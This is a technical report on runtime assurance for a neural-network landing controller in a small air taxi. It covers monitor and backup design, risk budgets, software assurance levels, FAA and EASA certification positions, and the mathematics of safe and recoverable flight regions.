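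Runtime assurance normally prohibits the monitor from using the learned components' outputs. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Synergistic Simplex* that the limited performance of trusted monitors is now a major bottleneck. The co-authors include Lui Sha, who led the original Simplex work. Their architecture lets the monitor use the learned outputs, and they derive conditions under which the safety guarantee still holds. Their main example is self-driving vehicles, so an air-taxi developer would have to show that the conditions also hold for an aircraft.

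The developer also has to decide whether to take certification credit for the learned controller, which means counting its correct behaviour as part of the safety evidence. Without credit, the monitor, switch and backup have to meet the permitted failure rate on their own, even if the learned controller issues the worst possible command at the worst possible moment. With credit, they can be less reliable, but the developer has to prove that the learned controller is rarely unsafe.

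Even if the safety argument takes no credit for the learned controller, how carefully to develop it remains an open question. Brat and Pai say that its developers should still be required to assure it when a monitor is present. They see this as a second line of defence, because dangerous interactions between the parts may appear only when they all run together.

### Performance requirements for the trusted parts

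A monitor that always selected the backup would never miss an unsafe command, but the aircraft would never land automatically. The trusted parts therefore need performance requirements too. This table combines ASTM's requirements and advice with what Peterson and colleagues wanted from the eCRM-001:

| Part | Performance | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Fly a smooth, efficient path to the pad; seldom need the backup | None if the developer takes no credit for it; otherwise a maximum rate of unsafe commands |
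| Input checking | State the accuracy, precision, update rate and delay of its data | Reject impossible or inconsistent data |
| Monitor | Keep needless interventions below a set rate; avoid switching back and forth | Detect danger in time; select exactly one controller |
| Switch | Add little delay | Accept selections only from the monitor; pass on only the selected controller's commands |
| Backup | Avoid harsh braking | Have a command ready when the monitor selects it; keep the aircraft inside the safe region |
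| Protected function as a whole | Change controllers without a harmful jolt | Operate only where the monitor can detect danger and the backup can recover; detect and handle failures of the trusted parts |

ASTM requires limits on delay and on jolts during switching, but only recommends that each project set an acceptable rate of needless interventions.

The designer has to account for the total delay between a sensor reading and the end of the recovery, including the time to detect the problem, choose and start the backup, and switch to it. The eCRM-001's monitor checks the aircraft at least ten times a second. At 60 feet per second (about 36 knots), the aircraft moves up to 6 feet between checks. A slower monitor would have to intervene further from the wall, leaving the landing function less room to manoeuvre.

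Comfort is mainly a requirement on the landing function, but it also affects the backup. Peterson's team gave the backup two seconds to stop the aircraft. At a constant rate, stopping from 60 feet per second in that time takes 60 feet and a deceleration of slightly less than 1 g. Allowing four seconds would be easier on passengers because it would halve the deceleration, but it would also double the distance. The monitor would then have to intervene earlier, which would give the landing function less freedom.

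*Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, by Neogi, Young and Dill, treats smoothing the switch between controllers as one of the tasks in judging whether a recovery action works. The plan for the eCRM-001 is to fade from one controller's commands to the other's and to alert the pilot. However, a slow fade could keep part of an unsafe command active for longer.

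A fade that mixes the two controllers' commands also seems to conflict with ASTM's rule that the output must have exactly one source at all times. The backup could avoid this conflict by taking full control immediately, starting from the rotors' current settings and moving smoothly towards its own.

**Availability.** Brat and Pai recommend that whatever causes the learned controller to fail should not also disable the monitor or the backup. Each flight control computer on the eCRM-001 has two independent processing lanes. The landing function runs in one lane and the monitor in the other. The backup runs in both, and the computer compares the two results. If they disagree, a second flight control computer takes over.

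The comparison can reveal a computing fault but not a bad landing plan, because only one lane runs the landing function. The monitor is therefore responsible for detecting bad landing plans.

The landing function still shares a lane with one copy of the backup. If the landing function got stuck in a long calculation, it could use up the processor time that the backup needs. Peterson and colleagues therefore required the operating system to keep the programs' processing time and memory separate. The safety of the whole arrangement depends on the operating system, which is not one of the five parts in ASTM's architecture.

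**Coverage.** A monitor is useless where no backup can recover the aircraft, and a backup is useless where no monitor can detect the danger. ASTM defines coverage as the states in which both are available:

coverage = (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ …)

Each M is the set of states in which one monitor can detect misbehaviour, and each B is the set of states from which one backup can keep the aircraft safe. The symbol ∪ combines sets, and ∩ keeps only the states they share.

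The designer must ensure that the protected function operates only in states from which the backup can recover the aircraft. For example, the eCRM-001's backup responds to danger by hovering, which the aircraft cannot do in cruise because its lifting rotors are folded away. The automatic landing function should therefore not start until the backup can bring the aircraft to a hover.

### Where does the learned controller end?

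A learned controller usually contains more than a neural network. For example, ordinary software may scale the sensor readings and handle missing values before the network runs, then turn the network's output into a usable command. Designers have to decide which of these steps belong to the learned controller and can therefore have lower assurance.

Fenn and colleagues compared several boundaries between the trusted and untrusted parts of the system. If only the network is untrusted, all the software before and after the network needs the same assurance as the monitor, which is clear but expensive. If the surrounding software is also untrusted, it can be developed less rigorously, provided that no trusted part relies on it.

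The monitor belongs outside the boundary around the learned controller, even though this duplicates some of the preparation software's checks. Both may, for example, reject values outside a permitted range. Everything inside the boundary needs the same level of assurance. If the monitor were inside, either it would drop to the learned controller's level and nobody could rely on it, or the learned controller would have to rise to the monitor's level, which runtime assurance was meant to avoid.

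A similar problem arises when the monitor is separate from the learned controller but uses data that the controller has already processed. Suppose the landing function smooths its distance readings to keep the planned path from jumping about. The smoothed readings lag behind the aircraft's real position, so if the aircraft is closing on a wall, they overstate the distance, and a monitor that used them would intervene late. Even if the monitor's own logic were perfect, its safety would depend on a filter designed to steady the planned path.

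Fenn and colleagues suggest that the checks the trusted parts rely on can go into a separate, trusted input function, while routine preparation, such as scaling numbers for the network, can stay inside the learned controller at lower assurance. The monitor then receives trusted data that has not passed through the learned controller.

The boundary matters less on the output side if the monitor tracks the aircraft's movement, as it does on the eCRM-001, because a mistake in the software after the network affects that movement just as a mistake by the network does. Checking the commands themselves is harder. The monitor needs a definition of a safe command, and Fenn and colleagues warn that a learned function running on fast, specialised hardware may get out of step with the monitor. The monitor could then compare a command with data from the wrong moment.

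### A worked risk budget

A risk budget can show how many missed and needless interventions the eCRM-001 could tolerate. The target is at most 10⁻⁷ accidents per flight hour, which is the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. For simplicity, the protected function gets the whole allowance here, although faults in the motors or batteries would use some of it in practice. The other figures are illustrative:

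- the learned controller issues unsafe commands at a rate of u = 10⁻³ per hour;
- the monitor makes needless interventions at a rate of n = 10⁻³ per hour;
- the backup fails in a fraction b = 10⁻⁵ of takeovers.

The unknown is m, the fraction of unsafe commands that the monitor misses. An unsafe command here is one that will cause an accident unless the backup takes over in time, so a late intervention counts as a miss. The accident rate is:

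accident rate = u × m + [u × (1 − m) + n] × b

The first term covers unsafe commands that the monitor misses. The second covers takeovers, both necessary and needless, in which the backup fails. Because m is very small, u × (1 − m) is almost equal to u. The budget then looks like this:

| Cause of the accident | Calculation | Accidents per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Backup fails after a necessary takeover | 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
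| Backup fails after a needless takeover | 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Monitor misses an unsafe command | 10⁻³ × m | At most 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | | At most 10 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁷ |

The monitor may therefore miss at most about 8 in 100,000 unsafe commands (8 × 10⁻⁵). A test that demonstrated this on its own, with 95 per cent confidence, would require the monitor to catch about 37,000 representative unsafe commands in a row.

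Needless interventions also add to the accident rate, because the backup can fail each time it takes over. At 10⁻² per hour, they alone would cause 10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, which is the entire target. The eCRM-001 makes about two flights per flight hour, so this is roughly one needless intervention per 200 landings, which a pilot might consider only a minor nuisance.

Brat and Pai suggest that a monitor with a more safety-critical job may be allowed more false alarms. The budget limits this tolerance. However, reducing needless interventions from 10⁻³ per hour to zero would raise the permitted misses only from 8 to 9 in 100,000, so once needless interventions are fairly rare, the designer gains more by reducing the number of unsafe commands or improving the monitor's detection.

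The budget probably overstates the danger of needless takeovers. The aircraft often has plenty of room when they happen, so the backup should fail less often than after a necessary takeover. A real project would use a separate backup failure rate for each type of takeover.

The budget also depends on how often the learned controller issues unsafe commands. If it issued ten times as many, backup failures after necessary takeovers would use up the whole target, even with a perfect monitor. With a tenth as many, the monitor could miss almost 9 in 10,000. Using the figure of 10⁻³ in the budget therefore takes credit for the learned controller and gives it a safety requirement.

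That rate can be checked by testing. About 3,000 representative flight hours without an unsafe command would support it with 95 per cent confidence, whereas a rate of 10⁻⁷ would require 30 million hours. But retraining the controller would then mean revisiting part of the safety argument.

Taking no credit for the learned controller's reliability avoids this but makes the other requirements much stricter. If the learned controller issued one unsafe command every hour, the monitor could miss, or the backup fail to handle, no more than about one unsafe command in 10 million in total. The backup would have to be more than 100 times as reliable as in the example.

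Neogi and colleagues propose judging a recovery strategy by how much it reduces the risk from a particular hazard. In the example, the trusted parts reduce the accident rate from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ per hour, a factor of 10,000. They warn against relying on the total reduction across several hazards, because a large reduction for a less serious hazard can hide poor protection against a fatal one. For example, stopping in a hover may prevent a collision with a wall, but it does not help an aircraft whose battery is almost empty.

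All these calculations assume that the failures are independent. Multiplying u by m is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the learned controller is unsafe than at any other time. A shared sensor could easily break this assumption. If it reports that a wall is further away than it is, the landing function may fly towards the wall while the monitor calculates that there is enough room. If one unsafe command in 1,000 had a cause that also made the monitor miss it, the result would be 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour, ten times the target.

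The backup can also share a weakness with the learned controller. Peterson and colleagues allowed the landing function and the backup to use identical copies of the layers that control speed and attitude. A second copy helps if one processor fails, but any design error would be in both copies. The error could cause a dangerous movement and then prevent the backup from correcting it.

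## How rigorously must each part be developed, and what do regulators accept?

A risk budget gives every part a failure rate, but nobody can put a rate on an undiscovered software mistake. Engineers deal with such mistakes by using assurance levels to control how they develop each part.

### Which level does each part get?

Under ARP4754A, the aviation industry's guidelines for developing aircraft and their systems, engineers assign levels in two steps. They first give each function a level based on its worst failure condition. They then pass that level down to the hardware and software that carry out the function, though some items can receive a lower level depending on how the function is divided among them. Most of the research on runtime assurance cites this edition, which Revision B has since replaced. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds advice on applying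 the new revision.

An automatic landing function whose failure could destroy the aircraft starts at level A by default. If a single learned component performed the whole landing, it would inherit that level. Fenn and colleagues consider relying on a single learned component plausible only for functions with minimal safety requirements, because engineers have no broadly accepted way to measure such a component's failure rate or demonstrate its assurance. They note that Cluzeau and colleagues claimed in 2020 to have determined such rates for a safety-critical aviation function, but did not make the essential explanation of their method public.

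Splitting a function between two parts changes the level each part must meet. When a simple monitor checks the output of a complex function, engineers commonly give the monitor level A and let the complex function drop to level C. When a main system has an independent backup, ARP4754A allows level A for the main system and level C for the backup. Fenn's team suggested reversing this for a learned main system, with the learned part at level C and the backup at level A. Runtime assurance combines the two arrangements, so the monitor, switch and backup all keep level A and only the learned controller drops to level C.

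The drop makes sense because an accident now takes two mistakes, one in the learned controller and another in the parts that should have caught it. Engineers can accept less certainty about the learned controller if they are very sure of those parts.

For the eCRM-001, Peterson and colleagues found that US rules for small aeroplanes accepted a lower level, C, for software that could cause a catastrophe on an aircraft of this size, together with a rate of one catastrophe in 10 million flight hours. The US rules do not require software levels under that standard at all for an aircraft that carries a single passenger, stalls at 45 knots or less and flies only by day in clear weather. For Europe, the team arrived at level A and a rate of one in a billion, based on the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) special condition for small vertical take-off aircraft. The same air taxi could therefore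 need a level C monitor in the United States and a level A monitor in Europe.

| Part | Conventional practice for a level A function | eCRM-001, US small-aeroplane rules | eCRM-001, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | A | C | A |
| Switch | A | C | A |
| Backup controller | A | C | A |
| Learned controller | C or higher | D | D |

The trusted level also extends to software outside the protected function. On the eCRM-001, the operating system, start-up program and software that handles input and output signals all take the monitor's level, because a fault in any of them could corrupt the monitor's data or stop its choice from reaching the rotors. Of the nine software blocks in the flight control computer, only the landing function and the maintenance program stay at level D. The maintenance program can run only when trusted software enables it.

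In the right-hand column, the landing function sits three letters below the monitor. Conventional practice allows two.

### What must a developer show before lowering the level?

According to Fenn and colleagues, when the trusted parts are at level A, current processes require the learned function to reach at least level C, and designers may take this reduction only once. The monitor must also correctly detect every failure condition of the learned function in all operating conditions, and no failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail.

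The limit of one reduction stops designers from counting the same kind of protection twice. Suppose the eCRM-001 had a separate collision-avoidance system, and the team used it to justify lowering the whole landing function from A to C. The team could not also use a monitor inside the landing function to justify lowering the planner from C to E. The two reductions together would leave software with no assurance inside a function whose failure can kill everyone aboard, even though each might look reasonable to the engineers who made it.

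Fenn's team thought it unclear whether a neural network can reach level C, which requires tracing the requirements to the lowest level of the implementation. A network's weights can't be traced to requirements, so it can reach level C only if regulators accept some other evidence instead.

Detecting every failure is harder still, at least for a monitor that watches the network itself. Fenn and colleagues listed several difficulties:

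- Many monitors that look for inputs unlike the training data are themselves learned, so they bring back the original problem.
- A monitor that checks whether the aircraft is within its intended operating conditions needs a complete definition of those conditions, which may be impossible for a function that interprets camera images.
- Some inputs look perfectly ordinary and still defeat the network. Nobody knew about these cases beforehand, so nobody can write a monitor to catch them.

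The eCRM-001 monitor avoids most of this because it checks the aircraft instead of the planner. Engineers must then argue that the monitor covers every physical limit that matters and that trusted sensors can measure each one, which they can do in the ordinary way. They cannot make this argument for a network whose errors do not show in the aircraft's motion, such as one that detects people on the landing pad.

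This requirement seems to conflict with a risk budget that allows the monitor to miss a few unsafe commands in every 100,000. They are compatible if the budget covers events such as a sensor failing at the wrong moment, while the requirement covers the monitor's design. A designer who knew that the monitor did not account for walls behind the aircraft could not justify leaving that flaw in place by showing that the aircraft rarely flies backwards.

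Fenn's team judged that only the last requirement, that the learned function must not disable the monitor, was achievable in principle. Engineers are familiar with keeping the two separate, as the eCRM-001 does with separate processing lanes, and the task is the same whether or not the monitored software is a neural network.

So a network can plausibly meet the isolation requirement, and it can meet the detection requirement for hazards that show up in the aircraft's motion. It cannot yet reach level C by the existing route.

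### Does a protected controller need a level at all?

Brat and Pai observe that ASTM's 2021 standard advocates runtime assurance for functions that have never gone through conventional development assurance. Similarly, Peterson and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the less trusted controller gets a lower development assurance level than the trusted parts, or may have no assigned level. They chose level D for the eCRM-001's landing function only tentatively, and wrote that its developers could use any level.

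The main argument for this freedom is that the safety analysis already assumes the landing function will behave as badly as possible, so the safety case does not depend on how carefully the function is developed. When Peterson's team moved the eCRM-001 to the stricter rules, they left the landing function at level D because the level A monitor protects it.

They also had a practical reason for the low assurance level, because they expected air-taxi companies to lack engineers who could write and evaluate advanced landing software at a high assurance level. The low level was meant for an early phase in which highly trained pilots, able to land by hand, would fly the first aircraft while the companies gained experience and improved the landing function. Data from those flights could later support certifying the function as a primary system for pilots with less training.

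Brat and Pai disagree. They want the learned controller assured as a second line of defence, because a developer has to demonstrate the safety of the integrated system. They also argue from ASTM's own advice that designers must not use runtime assurance to make up for a poor learned controller. Following that advice requires a way to tell whether the controller is poor. Brat and Pai treat the assurance objectives as that test, so they conclude that a developer who skips the objectives cannot follow the advice.

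That is a good argument, and the risk budget supports it. Without a limit on unsafe commands, the backup would have to be far more reliable, and few developers will want to pay for that. Most will rely on the learned controller behaving reasonably well, whether or not they say so, and will need evidence that it does. A developer can justify skipping assurance of the learned controller only if the trusted parts are designed for the worst controller imaginable.

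Peterson's team partly anticipated this. In their list of questions for designers, they ask whether anyone intends to take certification credit for the less trusted function and, if so, whether its level will satisfy ARP4754A and the ASTM rules. Designers are therefore free to choose any level only if they take no credit for the function. However, Fenn and colleagues describe no such exemption in ARP4754A. By their account, the learned function must stay at level C or above when the trusted parts are at level A.

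Brat and Pai do not name a minimum level for the learned controller. They require only that the trusted parts' level is never lower than that of the function they watch, and that it matches the worst outcome they must prevent. A developer could follow both principles with a level D landing function, so the practical dispute is largely about whether D is enough. Level D is attractive for a neural network because, on Peterson and colleagues' reading, it allows missing links between the implementation and the requirements. Going down to D would remove the obstacle at level C, but conventional practice does not offer that reduction for a level A function.

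The sources on each side are less independent than they look. Ganesh Pai co-wrote both the NASA memorandum and the paper with Fenn, and two people from Barron Associates co-wrote the 2020 report. The memorandum's recommendations are also preliminary and non-binding, intended to inform the FAA and the standards bodies.

### How much work does the lower level save?

Peterson's team counted the activities that the software standards would require for the eCRM-001's flight control computer, with and without runtime assurance. In the conventional design, both processing lanes run the landing function at the full level so that the computer can compare their results. With runtime assurance, one lane runs it at level D and the other runs the monitor. Each block of software needs 55 activities at level C, 64 at level A and 23 at level D, which gives these totals:

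| Software | Conventional, level C | Runtime assurance, level C | Conventional, level A | Runtime assurance, level A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing function | 110 | 23 | 128 | 23 |
| Monitor | 0 | 55 | 0 | 64 |
| Everything else | 770 | 770 | 896 | 896 |
| **Total** | **880** | **848** | **1,024** | **983** |

The saving is about 4 per cent in both cases. The 110 activities for the aircraft and its systems, which the team counted separately, do not change.

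The saving of 32 activities is small enough to depend on how the team counted blocks. In the conventional design, the team counted the landing function and the layers that control speed and attitude as separate blocks. In the runtime assurance design, the landing function has its own copy of those layers, but the team counted the function and the copy as one block. Counting the copy separately would raise the level C total to 871 and reduce the saving to 9 activities.

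The level A figure is less certain. If the landing function had to meet the conventional minimum of level C, it would need 55 activities instead of 23, and the total would be 1,015, only 9 below the conventional design. Peterson and colleagues also sketched a version for the stricter rules in which both lanes run a monitor, but their count includes only one. With the landing function still at 23 activities, a second monitor would add 64 and bring the total to 1,047, which is more than the conventional design needs. They also warned that authorities might ask for different processors, programming languages or compilers in the two lanes, and that their level A counts leave out the added complexity of having independent people do the checks.

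Runtime assurance saves work mainly when software is updated. Peterson's team considered a hypothetical improvement to the landing function under the level A rules. In the conventional design, developers would change both copies and retest the software that manages and compares them, which would take up to 464 activities. With runtime assurance, they would redo 60 activities: 23 for the landing function and 37 for the software that divides its commands among the rotors. The team described this as a reduction of up to seven times. Even with the landing function at level C, the total would be 92, about a fifth of the conventional figure. This advantage doesn't depend on how the dispute over levels is resolved, and it matters more for a neural network than for a hand-written planner because every retraining is an update.

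It assumes that the monitor stays the same. The team reasoned that the monitor's limits come from the aircraft's physical characteristics. But an update that let the landing function command higher speeds could still require a change to the monitor, because the monitor has to allow for the worst command that might arrive before its next check.

These figures count activities without measuring how long each one takes, so writing a plan counts the same as verifying the monitor against the requirements for its limits. Peterson and colleagues called the totals "not absolute" and acknowledged that working out the monitor's boundaries will take substantial effort. They recommended one study to measure that effort and another to find the point at which runtime assurance breaks even under the stricter rules. Until someone does those studies, the 4 per cent figure should not carry much weight. For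 a neural network, the comparison is also partly hypothetical, since nobody can complete all the activities in the conventional column.

### The FAA decides project by project

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe the American approach as applications first. The FAA asks companies to use existing rules wherever those rules work. Where they do not, the company and the FAA agree on a special method for that project and record it in an issue paper.

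The FAA sets out its general position in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) describes as a 31-page outline of the agency's approach. The roadmap is a strategy, so a developer cannot certify a system by complying with it. FAA slides (2024) describe a plan to gain experience with low-criticality functions before moving to more critical ones. They also distinguish "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in flight. The first approvals are for fixed systems. Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA expected to follow the roadmap with a policy statement towards the end of 2024, asking applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss a certification path early. It is unclear whether that statement ever appeared.

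Collins, for example, wanted to use a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needs far more computing power. Collins submitted a white paper describing the network, its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could meet the airworthiness requirements, and the FAA approved an issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards.

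Collins chose this function because it was level D. The pilot sees the recommendation and can ignore it, so a bad one does little harm. Peterson's landing function is also at level D, but only because the monitor guards against its errors, which could otherwise be fatal. The agreement with Collins shows that the FAA will accept a neural network at level D where the consequences of an error are minor, but not that a monitor can bring a dangerous function down to that level.

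A company could propose such an argument through its own issue paper, but following ASTM's runtime assurance standard, F3269, might not be enough for the regulator to accept it. F3269 was not among the ASTM standards that Peterson's team listed as identified for showing that small aeroplanes comply with US rules.

### EASA wants the learning process assured

EASA began with general guidance and is turning it into rules. Its concept papers describe learning assurance, which extends conventional development assurance to the data and the training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, this adds a second cycle to the usual one. Engineers still define the system's requirements and verify the finished system, but in between they define what data they need, check that it suits the intended conditions, train the model and test it on independent data.

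For a learned landing controller, the developers would have to show that the data covered the approaches, weather and obstacles the aircraft will meet. They would have to quantify how far performance might fall in situations outside the training data, and test how the network responds to noise and small disturbances. They would also have to show that converting the network for the flight computer had not harmed its behaviour, and be able to trace the installed version back to the data and training run that produced it. Evidence of this sort does not explain individual weights, but it is meant to provide equivalent confidence by other means and could stand in for the missing links at level C.

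Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only applications with no learned items at level A or B, and only networks trained in advance on labelled examples. They also report that EASA allows no reduction in level simply because the learned component is part of a larger system, so developers must apply the full rigour of the component's assigned level.

How strict EASA's limits are depends on what "assigned" means. If engineers may use the monitor to lower the landing controller from level A to level C, and then apply every level C objective to it, the controller falls within the limits. If the controller has to keep the level of the landing function as a whole, it stays at A and EASA will not consider it. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not say which reading applies to a function with a monitor and a backup. Neither reading gives much support for leaving the learned controller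 without any assurance. EASA's position is much closer to Brat and Pai's than to ASTM's.

EASA gives the opposing view some support. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) wrote that the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system. For example, it said that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies the tool's output. Runtime assurance applies much the same reasoning to an aircraft, but EASA did not extend the example that far, and a monitor has less time to check an aircraft's descent than a person has to check a document.

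The guidance is still changing. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and reward. Many experimental flight controllers are trained this way, and the earlier guidance did not fully address it. The proposed issue also covers EASA's Level 3 AI, or advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. These AI levels describe how people and the system share the work and are unrelated to assurance levels A to E. An automatic landing would probably be Level 2 under a pilot's supervision and Level 3 without a pilot. EASA did not mention lifting the limit on assurance levels A and B in its announcement.

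Binding rules are further off. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. A developer of a landing controller would also need the two later stages planned for the rulemaking, which cover acceptable ways of complying with the framework and changes to the existing rules in each area of aviation.

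EASA uses special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular project. Its 2023 roadmap reported that EASA was already using them to apply its concept papers to certification projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 paper lists its guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved airborne function.

### The shared standard is still a draft

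Both regulators look to industry standards for the detailed methods, but the most important standard, a set of guidelines for developing aviation systems with machine learning, is late. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE). If the regulators accept it, developers will have an agreed answer to what it takes to assure a learned component at a given level, a question Fenn and colleagues left open.

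EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. That September, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, gave a publication target of June 2026. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the responsible group's web page, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026 and a meeting on 7 December.

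The committee also plans separate reports with supporting information, worked examples and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, all due in June 2027. A company that trains its landing controller by reinforcement learning will therefore still be waiting for guidance well after the main standard is published, although EASA has already begun to address the technique.

### Has anyone approved a learned controller on this basis?

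The best-known systems that resemble runtime assurance do not involve a learned controller. The ground collision avoidance system on US military jets takes control from a human pilot and flies under military approval. Brat and Pai also count the integrity monitoring in satellite navigation receivers as an example, and it is a long-established civil use of a trusted monitor. It compares redundant satellite measurements, and when it finds a faulty signal, it only alerts the crew.

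The Collins altitude adviser, by contrast, contains a neural network and has an agreed method of compliance, but it relies on a pilot to judge its advice and never controls the aircraft. None of these examples is a civil function in which a certified monitor takes control away from a neural network. The first company to seek approval for one will have to persuade a regulator both that the monitor justifies a lower assurance level for the network and that the network meets that level.

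## At what point must the monitor take control away?

A monitor can justify a lower assurance level for the landing function only if it intervenes while the backup can still prevent an accident. If it waits until the aircraft reaches a limit, it intervenes too late. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time.

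The monitor has to establish whether the backup controller could still recover the aircraft after the learned controller's next action. Checking only that the predicted next state is safe is not enough. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows this in an example with three states. The untrusted controller can move the system from a safe starting state to a middle state, which is harmless in itself but leads to an accident whichever controller is in charge. A monitor that looks only one step ahead allows the move. Looking two steps ahead would prevent this accident, but not one preceded by a longer chain of states from which neither controller can recover.

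### Three regions, each inside the last

Peterson and colleagues used a procedure for this that Barron Associates had developed in its work for the Air Force. Designers begin with every quantity that affects safety, including structural loads, the condition of the motors and the wind as well as position and speed. One combination of values is a state. The designers then define three regions of states, in this order:

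| Region | States it contains | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (Type I) | States that the aircraft must never leave | The aircraft, its surroundings and the designers' margins |
| Recoverable (Type II) | Safe states from which the backup can reach a recovery target in a set time without leaving the safe region | All of the above, plus the backup, the target and the time |
| Permitted (Type III) | Recoverable states from which no command by the learned controller can take the aircraft out of the recoverable region before the monitor responds | All of the above, plus the monitor's delay and the range of possible commands |

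The safe region includes margins because nobody knows exactly where safe flight ends. Models are imperfect, sensors make errors and the weather changes. Peterson's team acknowledged that the size of these margins is often a matter of judgement.

The recovery target, Q, is the set of states in which the danger has passed, and T is the time allowed for reaching it. The flight does not have to end in Q, but the aircraft must be able to remain safe there. For the eCRM-001, Q is a hover with zero velocity, and T is two seconds. The aircraft may overshoot during a recovery, and switching controllers may disturb it, so the recoverable region must allow for both.

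The monitor checks commands at intervals, so it cannot detect a bad command issued just after one check until the next. To allow for this delay, the checking interval, τ (tau), must be at least as long as the longest possible time between a bad command and the backup taking over.

The monitor leaves the learned controller in charge while the aircraft is in the permitted region, and takes control away at the first check at which the aircraft is outside it.

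### Why the backup takes over in time

Suppose a check finds the aircraft in the permitted region, so the monitor leaves the landing function in control. Even if the landing function then issues the worst command it can, the aircraft will still be in the recoverable region at the next check, because that is how the permitted region is defined. If the aircraft is also still in the permitted region, the same reasoning applies to the following interval. If it is not, the monitor switches to the backup, which starts from a recoverable state and therefore, by the definition of the recoverable region, brings the aircraft to a hover without leaving the safe region.

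This argument uses only one fact about the landing function, the range of commands it can issue, so retraining does not move the regions unless it changes that range. But the argument does rest on several other assumptions:

- The landing function takes control only when the aircraft is already in the permitted region.
- The sensors report the true state, or the margins are large enough to cover their errors.
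- The model behind the regions predicts how the real aircraft moves, including in wind.
- τ covers the whole delay, including the time the switch takes.
- The monitor, switch and backup work as designed.
- The surroundings do not change in ways the model leaves out, such as another aircraft arriving over the pad.
- The aircraft can stay in Q until somebody takes over.

Some of these assumptions could easily fail on the eCRM-001. A hover is safe only while the battery lasts. Peterson and colleagues set τ to 0.1 seconds, the longest gap between checks, and assumed that switching takes negligible time. If the checks are that far apart, τ includes no time for the switch or for the motors to respond.

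### The two formulas

To turn the regions into something a computer can check, Peterson's team defined D(s), the signed distance from a state s to the edge of the safe region. D is positive inside the region and negative outside it. R(s, t) is the state of the aircraft t seconds after the backup takes over in state s. The smallest margin during the recovery is then:

g(s) = min D(R(s, t)), over all times t between 0 and T

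A state s is recoverable if g(s) is positive, meaning the aircraft stays inside the safe region throughout the recovery, whereas a negative g(s) means it leaves at some point. The edge of the recoverable region is where g(s) = 0.

The monitor also has to allow for what the landing function might do before the next check. If σ(s, u, τ) is the state that the aircraft reaches from s after τ seconds of command u, the worst margin is:

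h(s) = min g(σ(s, u, τ)), over every command u that the learned controller could issue

The monitor switches when h(s) is zero or less. The command u may change during the interval, so finding h(s) means searching for the worst sequence of commands. h(s) generally has no closed-form formula, but engineers can find it by simulation.

Taken literally, h(s) depends only on the state at the end of the interval and the recovery that follows, so an aircraft could leave the safe region and return within τ seconds without affecting h(s). The team's definition in words, however, requires the whole path, including the first τ seconds, to stay inside the safe region.

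### The landing beside a wall

The state of the eCRM-001 consists of its forward speed, its vertical speed and d, the distance to the nearest vertical surface. Peterson and colleagues required the aircraft to stay more than 100 feet from that surface, be able to reach a hover within two seconds, and avoid vortex ring state.

The last of these limits depends on both forward and vertical speed. The faster a rotor drives air downwards, the faster the aircraft can descend before it catches up with its own wake. The team estimated the speed of this downward flow for each of the six lifting units in a hover. The rearmost unit carries the least weight and has the lowest value, 37.24 feet per second, so it would catch up with its wake first. The team used that value for the whole aircraft and approximated the dangerous combinations of the two speeds with an ellipse. With no forward speed, the ellipse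 covers descents of about 14 to 57 feet per second. Above about 36 feet per second of forward speed, it covers none, because the aircraft leaves its wake behind.

The limits can conflict. An aircraft that approaches the wall quickly while descending needs to brake, but braking removes the forward speed that was keeping it out of its own wake. The backup therefore flies straight to a hover if it can, and otherwise slows its descent before shedding its remaining forward speed. If the aircraft is already in vortex ring state, the simulated backup escapes by accelerating forwards, which in this example is towards the wall.

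The team combined the limits in one expression:

D(s) = min(E(s) − 1, 2 − time to hover, d − 100)

E(s) is 1 on the edge of the ellipse and larger outside it, so all three terms are positive when the aircraft meets all three limits. D is not really a distance, because the terms have different units. E(s) is a plain number, the time is in seconds and the distance is in feet, so a value of 0.5 could mean half a second or half a foot. The mixed units do not affect the decision to switch, which depends only on the sign of D.

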